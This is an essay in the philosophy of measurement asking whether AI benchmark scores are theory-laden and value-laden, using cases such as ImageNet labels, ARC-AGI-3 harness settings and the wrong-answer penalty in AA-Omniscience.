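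Many claims don't need a network. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One might conclude that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Anyone can check the first claim directly by giving the system those questions. The second is about a construct and needs much more support. Without that support, the olympiad results are still good evidence for the textbook claim. So Freiesleben's argument seems right for researchers who insist on the word "reasoning", but they can often make a narrower claim instead.

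### Sound steps that do not join up

Even a well-supported claim about an ability may not lead to the conclusion that people care about. Reynolds considers a chain that begins with a language model's benchmark score. Someone reads the score as evidence of legal reasoning, expects a research tool built on the model to do well, expects lawyers to catch the remaining errors, and approves the tool on that basis. Separate studies might support every step and still fail to support the whole. In symbols, with $C_1$ and $C_2$ for two steps and $\mathrm{Warr}$ for "has enough support":

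$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

The expression $C_2 \circ C_1$ stands for taking one step and then the other. Combining separate findings about the two steps can give a wrong estimate. Suppose a system misreads 13 digits in 10,000, and a separate study finds that clerks catch nine out of ten misreadings. Multiplying the two suggests that about 1.3 errors in 10,000 will get through. But suppose the clerks in the study were checking smudged digits, which made them look twice, while the system mostly misreads clean digits that look like something else. The clerks might then miss nearly all 13, even though both studies were sound, because the studies covered different kinds of errors.

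Reynolds asks evaluators to compare the end of each step with the beginning of the next on five points: the object under test, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Shared words can hide a mismatch. For example, a benchmark and a law firm may both deal with "legal tasks", but the benchmark supplies the relevant text, while the firm's lawyers have to find it. Companies advertised their legal research tools as free of invented content, on the grounds that the tools look up documents before answering. A later evaluation found invented content in answers to more than 17% of queries.

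This applies whichever side of the dispute over networks is right. A network might show that a benchmark measures reasoning and that reasoning predicts success at some other task, but it would not show that either result holds once a company has built the model into a product and assigned a lawyer to check it. Reynolds concedes that Kane's account can already accommodate all these assumptions. In practice, though, different people gather the evidence. The developer has the benchmark results, the firm that uses the tool has records of the errors its lawyers caught, and neither can observe every step.

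## Theory and judgement inside the test

Every argument that connects a score to an ability starts from a score that people already accept. The neutrality claim is that researchers can read off this score without relying on a theory that any of them rejects, even if they disagree about what it means. Counting how often a system's answers match the MNIST labels seems to meet this condition easily, although somebody first had to choose the labels, the pictures and the test conditions. Philosophers of science have long argued that such choices bring theory into even ordinary measurements.

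### What an observer takes for granted

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) with the example of a visitor to a laboratory. The visitor sees a small iron bar swinging and a mirror on the bar throwing a beam of light along a ruler. The physicist watching the light says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. Inferring the resistance from the light requires a good deal of electrical and magnetic theory, and a person who doubted that theory would have no reason to accept the result.

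Duhem drew a second conclusion, about what happens when an experiment goes wrong. Write $H$ for the hypothesis under test, $A$ for everything the physicist assumes about the instruments, and $O$ for the observation that $H$ and $A$ together predict. Then

$$\big((H \wedge A) \rightarrow O\big) \wedge \neg O \;\Rightarrow\; \neg H \vee \neg A$$

As with Freiesleben's network of laws, the failed prediction does not show which part is at fault. Single answers on a benchmark have the same problem. If the scoring program marks a language model's answer to a sum wrong, the model may be unable to do the sum, or it may have answered "0.5" when the program accepts only "1/2".

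The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson thought theory came in even earlier, in the act of seeing, which he called "theory-laden". In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), he imagines the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho believed that the sun moves around a fixed earth, and Kepler that the earth turns. Hanson argued that although the same light reaches their eyes, Tycho sees the sun rise while Kepler sees the horizon roll away from it.

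Hanson's example is weaker than it looks. Kepler disagreed with Tycho about what was moving, but he still worked out his laws of planetary motion from Tycho's records of where the planets had appeared in the sky. The philosopher Jerry Fodor later gave another reason for doubt. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends, even to somebody who has just measured them. So at least some of what people see does not change with what they believe.

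Thomas Kuhn's 1961 paper *The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science* is harder to answer, because it concerns which readings scientists keep. Textbooks often print a theory's predictions beside the measured values, and readers take the close match as proof of the theory. Kuhn argued that students mainly learn from such tables how close a match to expect. No outside rule sets this standard, and it changes over time. Ptolemy's followers tolerated errors in his astronomy that Copernicus took as evidence against the whole system.

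Kuhn gave a chemical example the following year in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Copper forms two oxides, and under John Dalton's atomic theory, for the same amount of copper, one should contain exactly twice as much oxygen as the other. Joseph Proust, a skilled experimenter, had measured a ratio of 1.47 to 1. Once chemists accepted Dalton's theory, they had reason to treat such figures as errors and to repeat the analyses until they got better ones. Kuhn described this as beating nature into line. But the ratio really is 2 to 1, so in this case the theory helped chemists correct a bad measurement.

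None of this refutes the neutrality claim, because the claim rules out only contested theory. Duhem's physicist relies on electrical theory that nobody in the laboratory doubts. Two chemists who disagree about atoms can both trust a balance. The philosopher Peter Kosso described the requirement as independence, meaning that an observation can fairly test a theory if the instrument relies on a different one. A critic who finds theory inside a benchmark therefore also has to show that people who are expected to accept the score disagree about that theory.

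### Checking a thermometer without a thermometer

Early users of thermometers had no settled theory of temperature to fall back on. Suppose an instrument maker fills three glass tubes with mercury, alcohol and water, marks 0 on each in melting ice and 100 in steam, and divides the space between into equal degrees. Hasok Chang, who discussed Wedgwood's clay scale, reproduces nineteenth-century figures for such instruments in *Inventing Temperature* (2004):

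| Thermometer | Readings in the same five conditions |
|---|---|
| Mercury | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 |
| Alcohol | 0, 22, 44, 70, 100 |
| Water | 0, 5, 26, 57, 100 |

Each thermometer is right if its liquid expands evenly with temperature, but at most one of them can be right. The maker wants the temperature $T$, can see only the height $h$ of the liquid, and needs the function $f$ in $T = f(h)$. To find $f$, the maker would have to heat the liquid and record $h$ at known values of $T$, which takes a thermometer the maker already trusts. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination. The physicist Ernst Mach discussed it in 1896 and concluded that the choice of a standard liquid is a convention, much as Reichenbach later argued about measuring rods.

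Chang answers that scientists improved their standards in stages, each of which relied on the one before and also corrected it. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, which is crude but good enough to show that a liquid in a tube usually rises when things get warmer. They then trusted the tube over the feeling when the two conflicted, as when a cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer. With such instruments they looked for events that always happen at the same temperature, and used these as fixed points for numbered scales.

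In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without assuming that their fluids expand evenly. An object has only one temperature at a time, so two thermometers of the same design ought to agree. Regnault found that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers continued to agree. This counted against mercury, but it did not prove that air expands evenly, since all the air thermometers could have been wrong in the same way. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular fluid. He and James Joule ran experiments to estimate how far real gases departed from the theory.

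In *Scientific Representation* (2008), Bas van Fraassen argues that nobody can answer "What is temperature?" and "What counts as measuring it?" separately, because each answer depends on the other. This circle looks vicious only to someone who wants to start with no assumptions, and scientists always start with some. His view is close to Neurath's picture of sailors who rebuild their ship at sea.

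Eran Tal has developed a related view, the model-based account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises such accounts as treating measurement as the coherent assignment of values to parameters in a model of a process. Tal separates what an instrument indicates from the outcome, which is what people conclude about the object. For example, the official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom at absolute zero. No real clock contains one, so physicists model each clock and correct its ticks for the effects of heat, gravity and magnetic fields. In the simplest case

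$$\text{outcome} = \text{indication} + \text{corrections} \pm \text{uncertainty}$$

and both the corrections and the uncertainty come from the model. By this standard, a leaderboard mostly publishes indications, which readers then treat as outcomes.

Realists can reasonably reply that this circular history shows how people learned about temperature, not that they invented it. Sailors who corrected their compasses by their charts and their charts by their compasses still ended up with maps of real coasts. And if temperature were whatever scientists decided to call by that name, it would be hard to explain why Regnault's mercury thermometers disagreed. This reply only removes an objection; the positive evidence that temperature is real comes from the many laws of heat and gases in which the same quantity appears. A newly invented construct such as a model's "reasoning ability" has much less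 of that kind of support.

Even with a working thermometer, people need theory to know what arithmetic they can do with its readings. The encyclopedia points out that an object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Ratios make sense on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. A system that names 80% of digits correctly names twice as many as one that names 40%, but nobody has a theory of reading that would settle whether it is twice as good at reading.

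### How a photograph got its label

ImageNet's curators documented how they made its labels, which makes it easier to look for contested theory in them. The possible answers came from WordNet, a Princeton database that groups English words by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy, in which a miniature schnauzer is a kind of schnauzer and a schnauzer is a kind of dog. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how the organisers of the ImageNet challenge first chose 1,000 classes more or less at random from over 5,000, leaving out a few obscure ones. The organisers later added 90 classes of dog breeds to make the task harder, so a score on this test depends quite heavily on telling dog breeds apart.

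The pictures came from web search engines. At least ten workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs, looked at each one. They saw the name and definition of a class and marked the pictures that contained it. This is easier than naming a picture without a prompt, and it steers people towards the suggested answer. The curators removed duplicates and pictures that workers disagreed on. Each remaining picture received one label.

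Suppose a search for "desk" brings up a photograph of a desk with a laptop and a mug on it. The workers are asked whether it shows a desk, and they confirm that it does. "Desk" becomes the correct answer, so a system that answers "laptop" is marked wrong. If the same photograph had come up in a search for "laptop", the workers would probably have confirmed that too, and the system would have been marked right.

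This is common enough to matter. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate by Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues that about 20% of ImageNet's pictures have several plausible labels. Imagine a viewer with perfect eyesight and perfect knowledge of the classes. If each of those pictures had exactly two equally good labels and the viewer chose between them at random, the viewer's expected accuracy with one guess per picture would be

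$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.9$$

On these assumptions, a system that scored 93% would have picked up patterns in how people and search engines produced the labels, and would not see better than the perfect viewer.

The organisers dealt with the ambiguity by allowing five guesses, so "miniature schnauzer" and four absurd guesses could count as correct. Freiesleben and Zezulka contrast this with a more sensible answer to a picture of a dog sitting in a street, for which a system might guess standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier. All five are plausible, but the answer counts as an error if the label is "miniature schnauzer". By this metric, the reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The progress was real, but 3.57% is the share of pictures whose label was missing from the best system's five guesses, which is not necessarily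 the share it misread.

Counting matches with ImageNet's labels is as neutral as it was for MNIST, but the labels assume that each picture has one right answer. Probably nobody believed this as a theory of vision, since Freiesleben and Zezulka attribute the single label to the practical limits of annotation. Other researchers reject the assumption. When Lucas Beyer and colleagues rescored systems in 2020 with several labels per picture, the gains from one system to the next shrank, so estimates of how fast the field was improving depend on which labels one accepts.

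Beyer's team also used existing systems, trained on the original labels, to help correct those labels, a process that Chang would recognise. The systems proposed further labels for each picture, and people then judged the proposals. The new labels seem better because people who look closely at the disagreements usually side with the correction, as they do when a thermometer disagrees with a hand.

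### One model, two scores

The conditions of a test can make even more difference than its labels. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, in March 2026. At each step the player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but no explanation of the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a human baseline, and a perfect score means finishing every level in no more actions than the baseline.

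*Results*, ARC Prize's table of scores, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on this benchmark on 17 November 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *ARC Prize 2026* that it reached this score in a setup adapted to the provider's own software, and that the same model scored 70.3% in the standard setup. ARC Prize stands by both setups.

Developers call the software around a model a harness. It determines what the model receives at each step, what it keeps from earlier steps and which tools it can use. The use of two harnesses goes back to the summer, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. This puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. These models write out private reasoning before they act. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded this reasoning after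 every move. The model could still see a record of its moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of result.

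A third setup produced a much bigger change without retraining the models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan.

| Model | Games | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
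| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Zeng and colleagues' | 95.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Adapted to provider | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Adapted to provider | 100% |

The 95.35% is somewhat generous, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, with the model set to reason for longer, and kept the better result. The two GPT-6 Astra figures also come from different settings for how long the model reasons. With the longest reasoning in both setups, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the difference in settings explains little of the gap.

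The choice of setup can change which model ranks first and what the scores suggest about reasoning. In the standard setup, Faisal reports, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In the foundation's table, Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.72%, presumably from the adapted setup, and GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives standard scores from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the model did, but adapted scores from only 96.7% to 99.9%. Someone who saw only the standard scores would think that longer reasoning matters enormously in these games.

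### Which score is the model's ability?

A language model can't play a game until some software, called a harness, sends it the grid and carries out its moves. Every score therefore depends on a harness, just as every temperature reading depends on a particular thermometer. The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the lower score to the model and the rest to the software, but the lower score came from a harness too.

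ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to use exactly the same procedure for everyone, human or AI, but this requires deciding what counts as the same. The standard harness gives all models the same information in the same format. But the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, and GPT-5.6 Sol could not. It is a theoretical question whether a model's stored reasoning is more like a person's memory or more like a notebook brought into an exam, and the two organisations effectively answered it differently.

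Opticians face a milder version of this. They can test a patient's eyesight with and without glasses, and neither result is the patient's "real" eyesight. A driving licence authority cares about the result with glasses, while a surgeon considering an eye operation needs both. Both results are useful because opticians have a good theory of how lenses and eyes work together, which lets them predict one result from the other. Nobody has such a theory for models and harnesses. Researchers could start to build one by changing a single setting at a time and recording how the score responds, but OpenAI's headline comparison changed two at once.

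ARC Prize lists four components of what it wants to measure: exploring, building a model of the game, setting goals, and planning and carrying out a route to them. Remembering one's own reasoning is not on the list. If a model fails because the harness deleted its plan, the failure is weak evidence about whether it could make one. The 100% score therefore seems to be the better evidence of whether GPT-6.2 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize also has a case for the 70.3% score. Choosing which notes to keep is a skill too, and the standard setup requires it. ARC Prize thinks that a future system with general intelligence should manage under those conditions. A common setup also makes it easier to compare companies, since otherwise one company's lead might come from better memory software.

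Zeng and colleagues' harness is harder to classify. It supplies the method of writing the rules as a program and testing them, and knowing to do that is arguably part of the skill of working out a game. ARC Prize made a similar distinction when it tested GPT-6 Astra in a setup that let the model write and run code. It described the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and noted that the human players had no such tools.

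The human baseline involves judgement too. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among players who completed it, which leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would score 48%. A model that scores 50% is therefore far below "human level" on the official scale but slightly above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

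Still, OpenAI and ARC Prize never disagreed about the numbers. OpenAI accepted that its model had scored 7.8% in the standard setup, and ARC Prize later published results from both setups. By contrast, scientists in the disputes that the sociologist Harry Collins studied could not even agree on whether an instrument was working. A narrow form of the neutrality claim holds here, namely that people with opposed theories can agree on what a model scored under stated conditions. To agree on a statement that omits the conditions, such as "GPT-6.2 Astra plays these games perfectly", they would first have to agree on what counts as part of the model.

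### Andrews on the theory-free ideal

*The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) argues that the "theory-free ideal" is both impossible and harmful. The term refers to some writers' hope that machine learning will make theory unnecessary, because a program that finds patterns in enough data can discover how the world works without anyone's preconceptions. Andrews is criticizing the use of machine learning as a tool in the sciences and discusses benchmark scores only as part of judging a model, but the argument applies to those scores as well.

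The case for impossibility is short. Learning from examples means going from cases one has seen to cases one hasn't, and observations alone never justify that step. The philosopher David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century. Andrews adds a mathematical result from machine learning, the "no free lunch" theorems. A small example shows how they work. Suppose a program has to label two new pictures, each of which is either a cat or a dog. There are four possible answer keys. If the program says "cat, cat", it gets two right on one key, one right on two keys and none right on the last, which averages one out of two. Every other pair of guesses has the same average. For $k$ new pictures with labels $y_i$ and guesses $\hat{y}_i$,

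$$\frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{y}\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i] = \frac{1}{2}$$

where the outer sum runs over all $2^k$ answer keys. A program can beat another on average only if some keys are more likely than others, and that is an assumption about the world.

The argument works partly because Andrews uses "theory" broadly, to mean any concept or background knowledge that shapes an inquiry. Someone can accept that every program needs some assumption, such as that similar pictures tend to have similar labels, and still think machine learning needs much less knowledge of its subject than older methods did. Andrews denies that reliance on theory comes in degrees. This seems to be the weakest part of the paper, because its two case studies are most naturally read as comparing more theory with less.

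AlphaFold 2, the system that won the CASP protein contest, uses knowledge its designers built in about how proteins evolve, how their parts bond and which geometrical errors to penalise. Human choices also affect the study of gene activity in single cells, where researchers often reduce data with a huge number of dimensions to a flat plot and look for clusters. Users recommend this method as driven by data and free from human bias. In 2021, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on data with a known shape. The plot no longer showed that shape, and it contained groupings that were not in the original data.

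Chari and Pachter's check is strong evidence about that method, and it is essentially a calibration, like putting a thermometer in melting ice. But two cases can't establish that machine learning succeeds in science because of built-in theory. AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped some of its predecessor's specialised geometry and handled more kinds of molecule. Its designers still relied on a great deal of biochemistry, particularly in the data, so it does not support the theory-free ideal. It does suggest that researchers have to find out case by case how much theory a method needs.

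Andrews also separates the ideal from a more reasonable doctrine, that scientists should keep theory to its proper places so that an inquiry doesn't assume its own conclusion. The neutrality claim is defensible in roughly this form, and CASP meets this standard. The contest compares predictions with structures from laboratory experiments. Those structures also depend on theory, since a crystallographer infers the positions of atoms from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. But the competing teams all accept the physics of X-rays, and none of it depends on whose program is best.

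Even in protein structure prediction contests, the reference structures are not entirely independent of the contestants' predictions. During the 2020 contest, a laboratory led by Andrei Lupas had X-ray data on a protein whose structure it had failed to work out for about ten years. The team soon found the structure by using AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point. The circularity was limited because the finished structure still had to fit the X-ray data, and a bad prediction would not have led to one that did.

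## Value judgements in the choice of what to score

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about how to test a model, but not about what it had scored. The number of errors a system makes doesn't depend on who wants it to win, so this kind of agreement seems to support the value claim. But ranking systems on a leaderboard also requires someone to decide how much each kind of success and failure counts. Critics of the value claim think that moral and practical values inevitably enter these decisions. Its defenders think that scientists can avoid making most of these decisions or leave them to other people.

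### What the value-free ideal asks of scientists

When philosophers state the value claim as advice to scientists, they call it the value-free ideal. Under this ideal, scientists may use moral and political values to help choose a question, but should not use them to decide whether the evidence for an answer is sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the ideal from the thesis that scientists can, at least in principle, live up to it. Someone could reject the thesis and keep the ideal, just as people try to be fair without expecting to succeed completely.

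The ideal appeals to people who remember how some governments treated science. The Nazis condemned relativity because Jews had invented it, and a Soviet court sentenced the biologist Nikolai Vavilov to death because his genetics did not match the official ideology. Douglas writes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers separated the discovery of theories from their justification partly to keep science above the brutal cultural differences of the 1930s and 1940s.

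Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, give a more exact test. They look for "bifurcation points", where two people with the same evidence reach incompatible conclusions, not merely different ones, because their values differ. For instance, one economist might count the households that cannot afford a certain basket of goods, and another might count those below a certain point in the income distribution. Their results are incompatible only if both economists present them as the poverty rate.

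### How sure is sure enough?

The best-known argument against the ideal comes from *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953). Earlier critics had pointed out that scientists are only human and choose their topics by their values. Richard Rudner thought these points were too easy to answer, because defenders could reply that neither fact is part of scientific method. He therefore based his argument on something that clearly is part of it.

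Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but we can be much less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

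A short calculation makes the point exact. Let $q$ be the probability that the hypothesis is true, $L$ the loss from accepting it if it is false, and $M$ the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it has the lower expected loss when $(1-q)L < qM$, which is the same as

$$q > \frac{L}{L+M}$$

If both mistakes are equally bad, a probability of safety above 50% is enough to call the drug safe. If wrongly calling it safe is 999 times worse than wrongly calling it unsafe, the threshold is 99.9%. The scientist can use laboratory evidence to estimate $q$, but cannot get $L$ and $M$ from it unless somebody has already decided what counts as a loss.

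Carl Hempel later called this problem inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research, using experiments on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats as an example. Pathologists had to sort slides of rat tissue into benign and cancerous, and experts disagreed about many of them. A pathologist who fears overlooking a poison more than causing a needless ban has a reason to count the doubtful slides as cancerous. Values can therefore affect the data before anyone uses the data to test a hypothesis.

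Menon and Stegenga reply that the pathologists would probably agree on a plainer description of the slides that leaves out toxicity. This seems right, but the pathologists would still have to make a value judgement when they went from that description to a verdict. Raters take the same step when benchmark developers ask them to mark a chatbot's answers as harmful or harmless. They may agree on what the chatbot wrote and still disagree about the doubtful cases, because some worry more about missing a harmful answer and others about penalising a useful one.

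### Criteria that pull apart

The value-free ideal permits values such as accuracy and simplicity, which philosophers call cognitive or epistemic. Scientists would never need any others if these were enough to pick out the best theory, but Kuhn argued in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) that they are not. He listed five criteria that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in suggesting new findings. He agreed with the traditional view that these are vital, but each is imprecise and they often conflict.

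Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, had to choose between the theory that burning things combine with oxygen and the theory that they give off a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of what went into a reaction and what came out, which supporters of the phlogiston theory had hardly tried to do. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, and the oxygen theory could not. Each theory was more accurate in one area, so a chemist had to decide which area mattered more.

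Simplicity was no easier to apply in astronomy. Copernicus needed one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements, and Ptolemy needed two. But astronomers spent their time calculating where a planet would be on a given night, and Copernicus's system did not reduce that work.

None of this refutes the value claim. Kuhn showed that shared criteria can leave a choice open, but the thing that closes it does not have to be moral or political. A chemist may simply find weights more interesting than the look of metals. (The philosopher Helen Longino has gone further and argued that criteria like simplicity carry political values themselves.)

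Combining several criteria also poses a more formal difficulty. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories in the order X, Y, Z, scope ranks them Y, Z, X, and simplicity ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three criteria favour X over Y, two favour Y over Z, and two favour Z over X, so a majority vote among the criteria produces a cycle. As *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* reports, Samir Okasha used a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to argue that no rule meeting certain desirable conditions can turn such rankings into a single overall ranking. It would help to know how much more accurate X is, not just that it ranks first, but we would then have to decide how much scope a given gain in accuracy is worth. Averaging scores across benchmarks requires the same kind of decision, and even a single benchmark can require one.

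### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose two language models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and says that it doesn't know the other 45. The examiner gives one mark for a right answer, nothing for declining, and takes off $p$ marks for a wrong answer:

$$\text{score} = \text{right} - p \times \text{wrong}$$

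With a penalty of $p$, model A scores $60 - 40p$ and model B scores $50 - 5p$. The two scores are equal when $10 = 35p$, or $p = 2/7$. Model A leads for any smaller penalty, and model B leads for any larger one.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at $p=0$ | Score at $p=2/7$ | Score at $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 48.6 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50 | 48.6 | 45 |

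Choosing model A over model B gives ten more right answers and 35 more wrong ones. That makes A a good choice for a pub quiz, where there is no penalty for a wrong answer, but a terrible one for a pharmacist checking doses. A quiz player and a pharmacist could accept every figure in the same table and still reasonably disagree about which model is better.

The example differs from Rudner's in one respect. His scientist is unsure whether a hypothesis is true, and more evidence would help. Here nobody is unsure about the counts. With a million questions instead of 100, the two models might well keep the same proportions, and the pharmacist and the quiz player would still disagree. It is the model that runs an inductive risk each time it answers, and the examiner who decides what the risk costs. If the model gives its answer a probability $c$ of being right, answering beats declining when $c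 - p(1-c) > 0$, which gives

$$c > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

This is Rudner's threshold again, with $L = p$ and $M = 1$. With no penalty, a model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9 when it is more than 90% sure.

Setting no penalty for wrong answers, as many benchmarks do, is also a choice, though it can look neutral. It treats a wrong answer as no worse than an admission of ignorance. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four prominent language model benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) give no credit for declining to answer. On a multiple-choice test scored this way, a blind guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

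An examiner can sometimes choose $p$ for a purely technical reason. If each question has four options, a penalty of 1/3 makes a blind guess score zero on average, because $\frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{4}\times\frac{1}{3} = 0$. An examiner who picks that number to remove luck from the score need not have any view about harm. This is a fair defence of the value claim for multiple-choice tests of knowledge. The defence is weaker when the questions are open-ended, since there is no fixed chance of guessing right, or when the examiner wants to know which model people should use.

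### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, does penalize wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it to measure both how many facts a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. It has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gets as many answers wrong as right scores 0. This amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so model A would score 20 and model B 45.

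The penalty has affected the ranking from the start. When the index launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest share of right answers but Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first because it gave fewer wrong answers.

A year later the differences between models were large. Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In autumn 2026 this was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's late-2026 leaderboard ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first on the index with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46, although it has the highest share of correct answers, 68%.

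These figures allow a rough repeat of the worked example with real models. An index of 46 and 68% right imply that Claude Fable 5.1 got about 22% wrong. An index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% imply that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. The two models would tie if a wrong answer lost a little over half the credit that a right answer earned. For questions like these, Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does less than half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice for anyone who thinks the harm at least equals the good.

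Jackson and colleagues defend their penalty on practical grounds, writing that the index "aligns scores with a model's usefulness in expectation with real usage". This aim is reasonable, but it makes the penalty depend on what users care about, which varies from user to user. A penalty of 1 may be a sensible compromise, but it cannot be correct for both the quiz player and the pharmacist.

The instructions to the models are vaguer than the scoring. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a prompt from the test, which tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better. A model that took this to mean "answer only if you are 90% sure" would decline many questions on which the index would reward an attempt. Part of its low score would then come from misjudging how the test's designers weigh wrong answers against abstentions.

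Readers also can't avoid the problem by looking only at the hallucination rate. On an earlier leaderboard from 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of 0%.

### Words that describe and praise

The choice of $p$ is a value judgement within a formula. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Making Intelligence*, argue that values also enter through the words for what benchmarks are supposed to measure. Their argument relies on what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at the same time. Calling somebody open-minded describes how they respond to new evidence and also praises them for it. "Intelligent" works in the same way, as does "harmful", except that it criticises rather than praises.

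They draw a comparison with intelligence tests. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon made the first one in 1905 to help schools find children with learning difficulties. Such a test can include vocabulary, visual puzzles and repeating strings of digits, and somebody has to decide which abilities belong in it. Psychologists have tried to avoid this decision by replacing the word "intelligence" with a technical term. Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and used statistics to estimate a common factor, which he called *g*. Some researchers now propose to study *g* and leave arguments about the meaning of "intelligence" to others.

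Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li give two reasons why this does not remove values. First, psychologists also study narrower abilities, such as working memory, and *g* does not determine where one ends and the next begins. Second, researchers usually defend intelligence tests by showing that the scores predict how well people do at school or work, or how healthy they are. They choose those outcomes because people care about them, and predicting a trivial outcome equally well would not be a convincing defence.

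Benchmark developers make similar choices. SuperGLUE, a 2019 benchmark, averages the scores on eight language tasks into one measure of progress towards "general-purpose" understanding of English. HELM, from 2022, also includes the detection of abusive language, and its creators said openly that they selected tasks by what matters to society. According to Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, SuperGLUE's creators made just as much of a value judgement by leaving out abusive language detection.

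A defender of the value claim can accept nearly all of this, because the value-free ideal lets values choose the question. If SuperGLUE had claimed only to measure performance on eight named tasks, nobody's values would have affected whether the result was true. The problem arises when it gives the average a name like "language understanding". As in the economists' dispute about "poverty", people with different views on what matters would then draw incompatible conclusions from the same eight scores.

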